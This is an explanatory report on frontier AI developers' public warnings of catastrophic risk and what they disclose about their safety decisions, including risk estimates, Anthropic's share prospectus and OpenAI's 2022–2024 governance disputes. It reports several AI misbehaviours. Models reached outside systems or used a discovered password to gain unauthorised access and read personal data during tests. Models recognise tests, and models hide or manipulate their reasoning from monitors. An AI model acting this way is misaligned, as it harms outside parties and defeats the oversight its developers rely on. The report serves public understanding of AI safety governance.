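# What frontier AI developers say about catastrophic risk and what they disclose about their own safety decisions

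## What AI developers decide in private and what they publish

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are the best known. Leaders of these companies have said in public that the technology could kill very large numbers of people or end humanity. In October 2026, Anthropic told investors in its paperwork for selling shares that its own technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026).

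The same companies make internal safety decisions, meaning they decide, based on risk, whether to train, use, release, restrict, delay or stop a model, or whether to change the rules for such decisions. They make most of these decisions in private and publish only part of their reasons.

### Catastrophic risk, existential risk and p(doom)

Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on a very large scale, but definitions differ on how large. *California SB 53* (2025), a law on frontier models, sets the threshold at death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The incident must also involve a model that gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, that carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime with no meaningful human oversight, or that escapes the control of its developer or user.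 OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European law, uses almost the same figures but counts only deaths toward the 50, not serious injuries.

Existential risk is the chance that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future. The term "catastrophic risk" can also cover much smaller disasters. One airliner crash can kill more than 50 people, while extinction would kill over a hundred million times as many. A company that reports on its "catastrophic risk" to a regulator may therefore be discussing a far smaller harm than the one its chief executive describes in public.

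People in the field also share their "p(doom)", an informal term for a person's own estimate of the probability that AI leads to an existential catastrophe. There is no agreed definition of which outcomes count or over what period. An estimate of 10 percent may refer to extinction at any time this century or to a permanent loss of control within ten years, so averaging different people's estimates may combine the probabilities of different events.

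### Decisions over a model's life

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divided a model's life into research, internal use and external release. Safety decisions arise at each stage.

A developer has to decide whether to start a training run and whether to continue it once it has begun. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, proposes that no frontier run of reinforcement learning (a stage in which a model learns by trial and reward) should continue without structured safety documentation. Under such a rule, someone at the company would have to read the documentation and decide whether the run could continue.

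Developers also decide when to deploy a model internally, which means using it inside the company, often before or without any public release. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic set aside 24 hours to stress-test the alignment of Claude Mythos Preview, checking whether it behaved as intended under pressure, before opening it to wide use by staff. The paper explains that this decision matters because a model used internally may write the company's code, help with its safety research and produce training data for the next model, so a flaw in it can spread to its successors. Developers also have a strong incentive to deploy quickly, since Anthropic reported that staff who used Mythos Preview were on average four times as productive.

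The decision outsiders notice is whether to release a model. If tests show that a new model can guide a novice through making a known biological weapon, the developer must judge whether its filters and monitoring make the model safe enough to release.

One episode in August 2026 includes examples of the remaining kinds of safety decision. After an unreleased OpenAI model reached external systems during an internal cybersecurity test, OpenAI restricted its models by tightening network access and permissions across its research systems, paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, and began rewriting its safety rules, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). Rewriting the rules determines what will later count as a reason to stop, but it is easy to overlook as a safety decision because it doesn't immediately start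 or stop any model.

### Documents in which a decision can surface

A safety framework is a company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when a model reaches them. A capability threshold is the level of ability that is supposed to trigger stronger safeguards or a halt. OpenAI uses one close to the example of the novice with the biological weapon. Twelve companies had published a safety framework by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Nine of the frameworks set conditions for halting release, eight set conditions for halting development, and all twelve provided for revisions. A framework states what a company intends to do, so a reader cannot learn from it what the company did about any particular model.

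The usual source on a model's tests, risks and safeguards is the system card, a report that the developer publishes when it releases the model. A model used only inside the company may therefore never get one. Charnock and colleagues recommend a separate report on internal use every 90 days, or sooner if that use changes significantly.

In a risk report, a company goes further than listing test results and argues how much danger its models pose and why it judges that danger acceptable. OpenAI has committed to documenting such a justification for the models its framework covers, including the foreseeable conditions under which it would no longer hold. A company can document a justification without publishing it in full.

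In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed six safety incidents at once, together with a new process for reporting safety problems inside the company (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). A company that wants to sell shares on Wall Street must also tell investors, in a securities filing, what could go wrong with their investment. Anthropic used 93 of its filing's 335 pages for this, according to *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026). The rocket company SpaceX, which also owns an AI developer, used 38 of more than 250.

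Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of how they assess catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, by default every three months. The state exempts these summaries from its public-records law, so a few officials may know about a danger that nobody else outside the company knows about.

### The decision, the decider, the reasons and the evidence

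When a company publishes something about a safety decision, it can disclose that the decision was made, who made it, the reasons for it, and the evidence for those reasons, though it can stop after any of these.

In March, a hypothetical developer named Alder posts one sentence: "We are delaying our next model by six weeks to complete additional safety work." The announcement is true, but it omits who made the decision, the full reasons for it and the evidence behind it. Readers don't learn that the model broke out of its test environment in nine of forty trials, that the head of safety asked for six months, or that the chief executive settled on six weeks because a rival was about to launch.

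The same sentence would also have been true if the trials had gone well and Alder had mainly been short of chips, with a few routine safety checks left to finish. Readers therefore cannot tell from the post whether it is a sign of caution or publicity.

Developers tend to disclose only parts of how they make safety decisions. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the result. An outsider can learn from this who holds the power in general, but not whether the leadership overruled the advisers on a given model. System cards often contain pages of test scores for a model but little about how bad a score would have had to be to stop its release. California's rules on what large developers must publish alongside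 a new model require summaries of risk assessments and their results, and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. These rules do not require developers to disclose who made the decision or whether anyone objected.

### Reasons for withholding

The most familiar reason for withholding information is to protect trade secrets. If a developer revealed what share of its computing power goes to models it uses internally, rivals could work out its research strategy and might learn of a new model long before its release. Charnock and colleagues add a concern unrelated to profit, which is that rivals who see a competitor shift computing power toward automated research may speed up their own. They propose publishing rough or delayed figures and giving the exact ones to auditors or regulators.

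Security is a stronger reason to keep some of the material private. A precise description of how a company monitors its models often exposes weaknesses to anyone who wants to evade the monitoring, which could include a misaligned model, one that pursues goals its developer did not intend. But security justifies less secrecy than companies might like, because general methods for training a model to behave well can mostly be published without exposing any particular weakness.

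The risk of misuse comes mainly from publishing the evidence. A full account of how a model helped a tester toward a weapon would also help others seeking one. A company can withhold those details and still say what kind of danger it found, how serious it was and what it decided.

Legal exposure gives companies another reason to say little. Regulators and plaintiffs can use a company's admission that it knew of a danger and went ahead. California also forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith, so a company that says less has fewer statements to defend. Charnock and colleagues point out that a company may be reluctant to admit that its models work with limited human oversight, because the admission could draw scrutiny. They also cite the possibility that requiring companies to publish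 what they find could lead them to look less hard.

California lets developers redact the documents it requires in order to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as the reason for the redaction allows, and must keep the full text for five years. These conditions mostly help officials, because members of the public have only the developer's word that a passage was removed for one of the permitted reasons and not because it was embarrassing.

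Charnock and colleagues think companies could meet most of these concerns by publishing a summary and giving confidential detail to regulators and trusted evaluators. They concede that outsiders would struggle to verify the summary, but they believe companies have little incentive to mislead, because a written record could later be used against them. That seems right if someone eventually gets to compare the record with the facts, but companies have much less reason to be honest if nobody does.

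### Who the disclosures are for

Much of the disagreement about openness comes from assuming a single audience. In *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026) distinguish several. Investors want to know what could happen to their money, governments need information to make and enforce policy, civil society groups look for effects on people, and researchers need technical material for work on safety and security.

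Wallace works for Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that advises companies on responsible practice, and Allison-Hope consults for it. The organisation's *AI Disclosure Recommendations* (2026) is draft voluntary guidance for any company that builds or uses AI. It uses the accounting concept of materiality, under which information is material if omitting, misstating or obscuring it could reasonably be expected to influence the decisions of a report's main readers. For investors, that means whatever affects the company's financial prospects, so a share prospectus presents even human extinction as a risk to the business. For civil society groups, governments and academics, it means effects on people, society and the environment.

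The draft also grades how much each audience uses each kind of document. "Primary" means that the audience uses it widely, "relevant" that it uses it often though others are the main readers, and "limited" that some of its members may use it. Part of the grading looks like this:

| Document | Investors | Civil society and labor | Regulators | Safety researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Securities filings | Primary | Relevant | Primary | Limited |
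| Model and system cards | Relevant | Relevant | Primary | Primary |
| Voluntary reports on AI governance | Relevant | Primary | Limited | Relevant |
| Reports required by specific regulations | Limited | Relevant | Primary | Relevant |
| Incident reports | Limited | Limited | Primary | Primary |

If the grading is about right, the readers best able to judge a technical danger make little use of the filing in which Anthropic warned of it, and investors make little use of incident reports. Partnership on AI cautions that long disclosures can bury the material points, so 93 pages of risk factors do not prove candour. Its draft would have companies explain who holds ultimate authority and what thresholds trigger board attention or public disclosure, which are details that Alder left out.

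Rival companies, which the table leaves out, also read what developers publish, and not only to copy it. Anthropic publishes reports on the misuse of its models partly so that other developers can recognise the same threats. Charnock and colleagues note that a company can also point to a competitor's weaker safeguards as a reason not to improve its own.

AI developers usually tell the public about the risks, sometimes about their safety decisions, and seldom about their reasons or evidence. Between 2022 and December 2026, some of the missing information came out through former directors, staff, court records, incident investigations and outside evaluators. These cases let us examine how much an outsider can learn from a company's public warning without seeing the reasoning behind it.

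## Public warnings of extinction, from the 2023 statement to Anthropic's share prospectus

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published its *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence saying that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included the chief executives of the three best-known developers: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The heads of two smaller developers, Inflection AI and Stability AI, also signed, as did Microsoft's chief technology officer and two co-founders of xAI, Elon Musk's company.

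The Center deliberately kept the text short. It explained that people can find it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and it wanted experts to see how many others shared their worry. The sentence contains no probability, date or account of how extinction would happen, and it doesn't commit signatories to any action. People with very different beliefs could therefore sign it honestly, including someone who put the chance of extinction at one in a thousand over the century and someone who expected it within ten years.

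### Estimates and essays up to July 2026

Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, from September 2026, lists several percentages that prominent figures have since given. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the danger, has estimated a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI causes human extinction. Musk has put the risk as high as 20 percent. Amodei told Axios in 2025 that there was a 25 percent chance that things go "really, really badly".

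Amodei has written more about these dangers than any other chief executive of a large developer. In January 2026 he published a 38-page essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, which the Axios article *Anthropic's warning to the world* quotes at length. He asked readers to imagine 50 million people, each more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, appearing somewhere in the world in about 2027. He thought a security official would describe this to a head of state as perhaps the worst national security threat ever.

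He was most worried about biology. Over a few years and with millions of potential attackers, he saw a real danger that somebody would carry out a large biological attack, with casualties "potentially in the millions or more", though he said he would bet against one happening as soon as AI made it widely possible. He also named AI companies as a danger, because they control the data centres, the models and the expertise, and could use their products to "brainwash" their users. He wrote that their governance "deserves a lot of scrutiny".

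By June, Amodei was arguing in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that part of the danger was already present. He cited Claude Mythos Preview, whose skill at finding software vulnerabilities had alarmed people in cybersecurity. He thought biological risks might soon follow and that serious risks from AI acting on its own "may not be far behind". He compared existing models to cars, aircraft and drugs, which can kill many people if badly designed, and he wanted a regulator with the power to block releases. He wrote that models might at some point, "perhaps relatively soon", become more like nuclear material and threaten humanity as a whole, but he advised against writing laws for that stage yet.

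In July, employees of several frontier companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support tools for slowing AI development. Pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up, without stopping development. Unlike the 2023 statement, the letter asked for something specific, which would slow down the signatories' own employers if it happened. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) counts more than 1,100 signatories, including OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founders of Anthropic, while *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) gives more than 1,300.

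### September 2026

On September 6, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the essay *An Alien Mind* on the company's website (Pachocki, 2026). The essay bases its argument on the limits of current safety methods. A model learns its values in training, but researchers have no satisfactory theory of how those values will carry over to situations that the training did not cover, so they have to check by observation. OpenAI's main method is to monitor the "chain of thought", the reasoning that a model writes out as it works. The company avoids rewarding or punishing that reasoning in training because doing so could teach the model to hide its intentions.

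Pachocki reported that this method was becoming less reliable. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and to other AIs, which OpenAI often has to supervise. They are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without writing it out. He concluded that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer.

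He gave no probability of disaster. He wrote that OpenAI was focusing its research on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, because he saw no other way to stay at the frontier. In a companion post that Fortune (2026) describes, OpenAI said that people still decided whether to scale, pause or deploy its systems, and that each researcher was running more experiments than at any time since it began counting in January 2025. Two days after the essay, according to Nolan, OpenAI told reporters that it had begun training a much more powerful model on August 28. In the essay, the chief scientist said he wanted slower progress but did not disclose that the next large training run was already under way.

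Within two days of Pachocki's essay, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked on training models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, announced that he had resigned. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote. He thought that OpenAI's staff had not grasped the stakes, and that Anthropic's staff had but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they trusted no rival to be as careful. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* quotes him as writing that AI's developers "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He added that executives choose sensible-sounding words for the press and express fear in private.

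Two senior colleagues still at Anthropic publicly backed him. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science team, wrote that he and others "really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance at more than 10 percent within the next decade. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and was "not clearly on track" to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads research there on overseeing models, wrote in a personal capacity that extinction or something similarly bad could come in the next few years. He added that more senior employees were generally more concerned.

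Hubinger's admission about the missing plan is more useful to an outsider than his percentage, which is his own judgement of the future. The admission describes the state of work inside the company, which he is paid to know about, and anyone can later check it against what Anthropic publishes.

Coxon's post passed 100 million views within days. Lichtenberg compares it with a very similar resignation post by Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in May 2024, which drew 6.1 million views, and with one by Mrinank Sharma of Anthropic in February 2026, which drew about a million. He suggests that people were more willing to listen to Coxon because they were already angry about data centres. He also cites the "availability cascade", an idea from the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in which a belief seems more plausible because people keep hearing it. True and false beliefs can both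 spread this way, so the size of Coxon's audience is not evidence that he was right.

In the same week, Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI, joined the company's board and the committee that oversees its safety decisions. If people build superintelligence without more robust alignment, he had written publicly, "I expect we will permanently lose control of it", and then "most people could die".

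In the middle of the month, Amodei (2026) published his next essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that talk of slowing down had made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. He had changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, and because a swarm of OpenAI agents had broken into the company Hugging Face during a test. He worried that in 6 to 12 months a swarm with similar faults and greater abilities could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

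He proposed three steps. The first was embedded evaluators, meaning outside assessors who work inside a company with nearly the same access as an employee. Anthropic committed only to this step. The second was for companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and the third was for governments to seek agreement with authoritarian states.

Later in September, Altman addressed a United Nations Security Council session on artificial intelligence. According to Axios, he and other OpenAI leaders had already said that AI was moving into a frightening and uncontrollable phase.

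### Comparing the estimates

In 2022, before the companies gave any of these figures, the research group AI Impacts surveyed machine learning researchers. Nolan reports that the typical answer was a 5 percent chance that AI advances would cause extinction or something similarly severe, and 10 percent when the question was about people losing control of advanced AI. The table lists these results with the later statements.

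| Speaker | Date | Probability | Outcome | Time span |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical researcher, AI Impacts survey | 2022 | 5% | Extinction or similarly severe outcome from AI advances | Not given |
| Typical researcher, narrower question | 2022 | 10% | The same, through loss of control | Not given |
| Geoffrey Hinton, formerly of Google | 2023 onward | 10–20% | Extinction, or "catastrophe" in some reports | Not given |
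| Elon Musk, xAI | Not given | Up to 20% | Extinction | Not given |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 2025 | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | Not given |
| Jacob Coxon, formerly of Anthropic | September 2026 | None ("could") | AI kills everyone | By the end of the decade |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | September 2026 | Over 10% | AI kills all humans | Next decade |
| Paul Christiano, OpenAI board | September 2026 | None ("I expect") | Permanent loss of control, if superintelligence comes without better alignment | Not given |
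| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | September 2026 | None ("could") | Botnet takes over the internet | 6–12 months |

Amodei's 25 percent may not be the gravest figure here, because his 2025 remark to Axios was about things going "really, really badly," which could happen without human extinction. For instance, a dictatorship could use AI to make itself permanent, a prospect he has said terrifies him. Nolan, writing about the prospectus, puts Amodei's estimate at 10 to 25 percent and describes it as the probability that AI destroys humanity, which is a narrower outcome.

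The missing time spans matter even more. If Hubinger means exactly 10 percent over ten years and the danger is the same every year, the annual risk is about 1 percent, which would add up to roughly 54 percent by 2100. If Musk's 20 percent covers the whole period to 2100, also with equal risk each year, the annual risk is about 0.3 percent, or about 3 percent over the next ten years. Musk's figure is twice as large as Hubinger's, but on these assumptions it implies less than a third of the danger in the coming decade.

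The danger is unlikely to be the same every year. Many people who fear superintelligence expect most of the risk to come around the time it arrives, so someone who expects it soon might give nearly the same estimate for the decade as for the century. Without knowing the time span an estimate covers, an outsider cannot tell whether the speaker thinks the risk is concentrated around that arrival or spread evenly over the years.

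Christiano's statement is conditional, and turning it into an overall probability takes two numbers that Christiano did not give. If a person thought there was a 50 percent chance that someone builds superintelligence without robust alignment, and an 80 percent chance of losing control if that happens, the overall probability of losing control this way would be 40 percent.

The survey's typical estimate for extinction through loss of control of AI was twice as high as the one for extinction from AI in general. It cannot be more likely, because loss of control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction. The wording of the question or the mix of people who answered it must have affected the result, so a difference between 10 and 20 percent in the table may mean very little. Axios writes that a 10 percent estimate inside a lab can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. Nobody has a record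 for superintelligence comparable to the counts of flights and crashes used to calculate an airline's accident rate.

### Leaders who dismiss the danger

Other company leaders reject the premise. Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French developer Mistral, told *The New York Times* in April 2024 that he did not believe in artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most mental work) and that talk of it was "about creating God". Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, told *The Wall Street Journal* later that year that warnings of an AI threat to humanity were "complete B.S." He had long argued that language models lack basic abilities that a dangerous system would need, such as planning and understanding the physical world.

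Both men spoke before the incidents and advances of 2026, so their remarks show how divided the industry was in 2024 but do not address Pachocki's later argument about monitoring. They also had commercial reasons to play down the danger. Mistral and Meta gave away the weights of many of their models (the files that let anyone run and modify them), and strict rules on dangerous models would have made that harder. Readers therefore have as much reason to suspect the motives behind the reassurances as those behind the warnings.

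### The danger as described to investors

Anthropic had to describe the same danger in a legal document when it offered shares to the public. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026), published in the week of Coxon's resignation, raised the question of how the lawyers would word the risk that a client might end civilisation. In the October filing, Anthropic wrote that "[c]oncerns have been raised both within our organization and by other researchers" that sufficiently advanced AI could pose catastrophic or existential risks if developers build and run it without appropriate safeguards. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes the sentence in full.

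Anthropic worded the warning very carefully. It told investors that people had raised concerns, which would be true however small or large the chance of extinction was. It didn't say in that sentence whether its management shared the concerns, and it tied the danger to a lack of appropriate safeguards. Hubinger had written a few weeks earlier that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Mowshowitz (2026), a writer who follows the industry, complains in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that existential risk appears only briefly and in the passive voice. He thinks Anthropic played the danger down "quite a lot" to sound like a normal company.

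US securities law helps explain the caution. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares in an offering can sue if the registration statement, which contains the prospectus, misstates a material fact or omits one that readers needed in order not to be misled. They don't have to show that the company meant to deceive them. The company's main defenses are to prove that a buyer already knew the truth or that something else caused the loss. Directors and the banks that sell the shares can also be liable, unless they prove that they investigated with reasonable care. Congress gave companies some protection for forecasts that turn out wrong, but it excluded initial public offerings.

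No such rule covers an essay on a chief executive's website. An investor could still sue for fraud over such an essay, but would have to prove, among other things, that the author knew a statement was false or was reckless about its truth, and that the statement was connected with the buying or selling of shares. California's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk also applies, with an exception for statements made in good faith. Amodei therefore took little legal risk in writing that a botnet could take over the internet within a year, while the same forecast in the prospectus would have needed a lawyer's approval.

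Companies face this liability mostly for saying too little about a danger. Shareholders who lose money rarely complain that a company warned them too much, so lawyers tend to list every risk they can think of. Anthropic's risk factors run to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 for Meta when it went public, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026). But the quantum-computing company Quantinuum used 50,400, so a long section is not in itself a sign that a company's technology could cause human extinction. The filing mentions extinction because Anthropic's lawyers thought it unsafe to leave out, which is little indication of how likely the company thinks it is.

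Outsiders can learn more from a company's statements about past events, because the company has little room to plead honest error if it gets them wrong. American courts have also let shareholders sue companies for presenting a danger as hypothetical after it had occurred, as a federal appeals court did in a 2021 case against Google's parent, Alphabet. Anthropic wrote that its safeguards "have been and may in the future again be circumvented", and that its most capable models have shown abilities that could meaningfully help people seeking chemical or biological weapons. Mills also found a disclosure that four Anthropic models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. One used a password it had discovered to gain administrator access, then changed settings and read an individual's personal information. Anthropic said it had found no evidence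 that the models were pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks.

Several of the risk factors concern how well Anthropic can judge its own models. The company told investors that models may recognise when it is testing them, and that this places "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". Executives who rely on test results to approve a model may therefore be relying on behaviour that the model shows only under test. The company also acknowledged that a flaw in one model could pass into the next. *Anthropic’s IPO statement* (Carpenter, 2026) quotes the company's warning that it might not notice a significant acceleration in its own development "until after it has occurred".

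Investors learned less about how the company responds to these risks. Reuters saw a draft of the prospectus in September and reported that Anthropic did not disclose how much it spends on safety research (The Straits Times, *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*, 2026). The company had said separately that safety work took about 6 percent of its research computing power in a sample week in July. In the draft, Anthropic described a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of new models as "inherent to remaining at the frontier". It released a new version of its Opus model ten days after Amodei's essay on pacing. Mowshowitz reads the final filing as confirmation that Anthropic will not slow down alone and that it expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to achieve recursive self-improvement.

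Anthropic's filing also warns investors that the company's public statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation", as quoted in Chakravorti (2026), *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*. If Anthropic had left existential risk out of the filing, a plaintiff could have used Hubinger's post as evidence that people inside the company knew about it. As a public company, Anthropic now has a reason to ask its staff to write fewer such posts, which would leave outsiders with less information.

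### Hype, regulatory capture and distraction

Some critics think the warnings are a form of advertising, because a company that calls its product powerful enough to end the world is also telling customers and investors that the product is very powerful. Axios reports that many people took Hubinger's post as fear marketing, since it came weeks before a share sale that could have valued Anthropic at $2 trillion. The State of AI, a news site, argues that for years Anthropic had unusually little to lose by discussing existential risk, because the subject set the company apart as the careful one. Economists call a statement "cheap talk" when the speaker loses nothing by making it, whether or not it is true.

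Coxon told Axios in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* that he left after four months, when his shares would have vested after six. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said. He still holds equity in OpenAI, which he had just accused of acting irresponsibly, so he would benefit from a general rise in the value of AI companies. Giving up his Anthropic shares is good evidence that he was sincere, because someone who didn't mean what he said would be unlikely to give up the money. It is much weaker evidence that he was right about the danger. He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep ahead of its competitors, but he feared that the race would force it to do so later.

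Defenders of the warnings also point out that most large technology companies play the risk down. They argue that Meta and Mistral would have taken up talk of extinction if it reliably sold software. This argument is weaker than it looks, since a reputation for caution may be valuable to one company because its rivals don't have it. Ortutay notes that Anthropic courts business customers by stressing safety.

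The history of the belief that AI could cause extinction is harder to explain as marketing. The researchers in the AI Impacts survey gave their answers before ChatGPT existed, and the 2023 signatories included academics such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The tone of the prospectus also counts against the simplest version of the charge, that Anthropic warns of extinction to raise its share price. A company doing that would have reason to emphasize the risk to investors, but by Mowshowitz's account Anthropic played it down. Legal caution could also explain the tone, and a company can benefit commercially from warnings it sincerely believes.

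A second accusation is regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules that govern it for its own benefit. Testing and audits cost roughly the same for a small company as for a large one, so strict rules can protect established companies from smaller competitors. PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) reports that experts and former government evaluators told the Associated Press that Anthropic and OpenAI appeared to be seeking public favour and trying to set the terms of their own safety rules. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, made the charge more bluntly in June 2025, saying Amodei thought AI was so frightening that only Anthropic should build it. Anthropic replied that Amodei had never claimed that.

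The details of Amodei's proposals give support to both sides of the argument over motives. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* he asked for compulsory outside tests only for models above a certain threshold of computing power, which would spare most small companies. The government could also block Anthropic's own releases, an odd thing for a company to request if it wanted only to hold back its rivals. But the threshold would catch any newcomer once it became a serious competitor. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei promised that coordinated pacing would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage", and conceded that some forms of coordination would be legally difficult without government support. Competition law exists partly to stop leading companies from agreeing to limit what they produce. Whether a pacing agreement would serve safety or the companies would depend on who sets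 the limits and who checks them, and arguing about motives cannot settle that.

Critics who work on the present harms of AI, such as biased decisions and misinformation, say that talk of extinction distracts from those harms. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three preregistered online survey experiments with a total of 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate harms or stressed its benefits. Those who read about catastrophe became more worried about it, but no less worried about immediate harms. Overall, participants were much more worried about immediate harms than about existential ones.

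The experiments are good evidence against the idea that the public has a fixed amount of worry. But they measured what people said soon after reading a few headlines, not how legislators divide their time, how foundations spend their money or what companies choose to disclose. Chakravorti examined disclosure by comparing Anthropic's prospectus with a register of 103 AI risks that he and Oxfam keep. The register includes people in the Netherlands wrongly flagged by a fraud algorithm and Kenyan workers who had to label traumatic material for AI training. Anthropic mentioned over-reliance on AI once in the filing and did not mention the loss of human skills. Chakravorti proposes that the company also publish a "Public Risk Statement" on how its products could harm people who never bought its shares.

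## OpenAI's safety decisions of 2022 to 2024, as later told by directors, staff and court records

Outsiders can partly compare OpenAI's public account of its safety decisions from 2022 to 2024 with what its directors and staff knew at the time, which is rarely possible for an AI developer. The board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, and several safety researchers resigned and criticised the company in 2024. Former executives and directors later had to answer questions under oath in a lawsuit brought by co-founder Elon Musk.

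A witness who lies under oath risks prosecution and has to face questions from the other side's lawyers. A former employee who talks to a reporter risks less, and an anonymous source risks even less. But a sworn witness may honestly repeat a colleague's mistake, and much of the sworn evidence against Altman originally came from one colleague, Mira Murati, then chief technology officer.

### The test of GPT-4 in India

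OpenAI and its largest investor, Microsoft, had a joint "deployment safety board" to review new models for major risks before release. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it said it had spent six months making the model safer. It did not mention that Microsoft had already tried an early version on Bing users in India.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI, told *The New York Times* in June 2024 (in an article republished by the NZ Herald) he had heard that Microsoft went ahead with the test in 2022 without the safety board's approval. Microsoft denied it, and Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* pointed out that this was his only specific complaint in the article. Later that month Microsoft changed its answer and confirmed his main point. It told the *Times* that Bing had run small tests with results from an early version of GPT-4, and that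 the safety board had not reviewed the tests beforehand.

People still dispute what Altman told his directors. Windows Central, summarising a report on his dismissal, writes that he attended a board meeting without telling the directors about the test. OpenAI's lead counsel rejected the report's allegations.

### GPT-4 Turbo and the safety board

OpenAI announced GPT-4 Turbo, a cheaper and more capable version of GPT-4, on November 6, 2023, eleven days before its board dismissed Altman. Customers heard nothing about a disagreement inside the company over whether the safety board had to review the new model.

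Murati described the disagreement in a video deposition that jurors watched in May 2026. She said Altman had told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared the model to skip the safety board. When a lawyer asked whether that was true, she said "no" (Harrison Dupré, *Under Threat of Perjury*, 2026). Murati had checked with Jason Kwon, who had been the company's general counsel (TechYes, *Openai musk v altman mira murati*, 2026).

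Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist and a director, had made the same accusation in a memo to the board in 2023. In his October 2025 deposition, he said he had got the story from Murati and never asked Kwon about it. He didn't know whether the safety board had reviewed GPT-4 Turbo, or whether Altman had opposed a review. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". His memo therefore shows that Murati was telling this story in 2023, but it doesn't independently confirm her account.

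Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, contended that Altman had released the model without any safety review. According to the Piedmont Exedra, David Schizer, Musk's paid expert on nonprofit governance, testified that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. But Schizer was assuming that Molo's account was true. Murati's testimony supports the narrower claim that Altman misreported what the lawyers thought. She called her criticism of him "completely management related".

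### "Not consistently candid"

On November 17, 2023, the board announced that it had removed Altman because he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". It gave no examples. The next day the chief operating officer told staff that the cause was a breakdown in communication and had nothing to do with the company's safety practices. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and Altman was back within five days.

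OpenAI then hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. In March 2024 the company published a summary of the findings but not the report. According to the summary, the old board had lost trust in Altman, its decision to fire him did not come from concerns about product safety, and his conduct had not required his removal. He rejoined the board that month.

Helen Toner, one of the directors who had voted to dismiss Altman, said on a podcast in May 2024 that the board had learned about the release of ChatGPT from Twitter. She also said Altman had several times given directors inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Bret Taylor, the new chair, replied that the investigation had found no safety concerns behind the dismissal.

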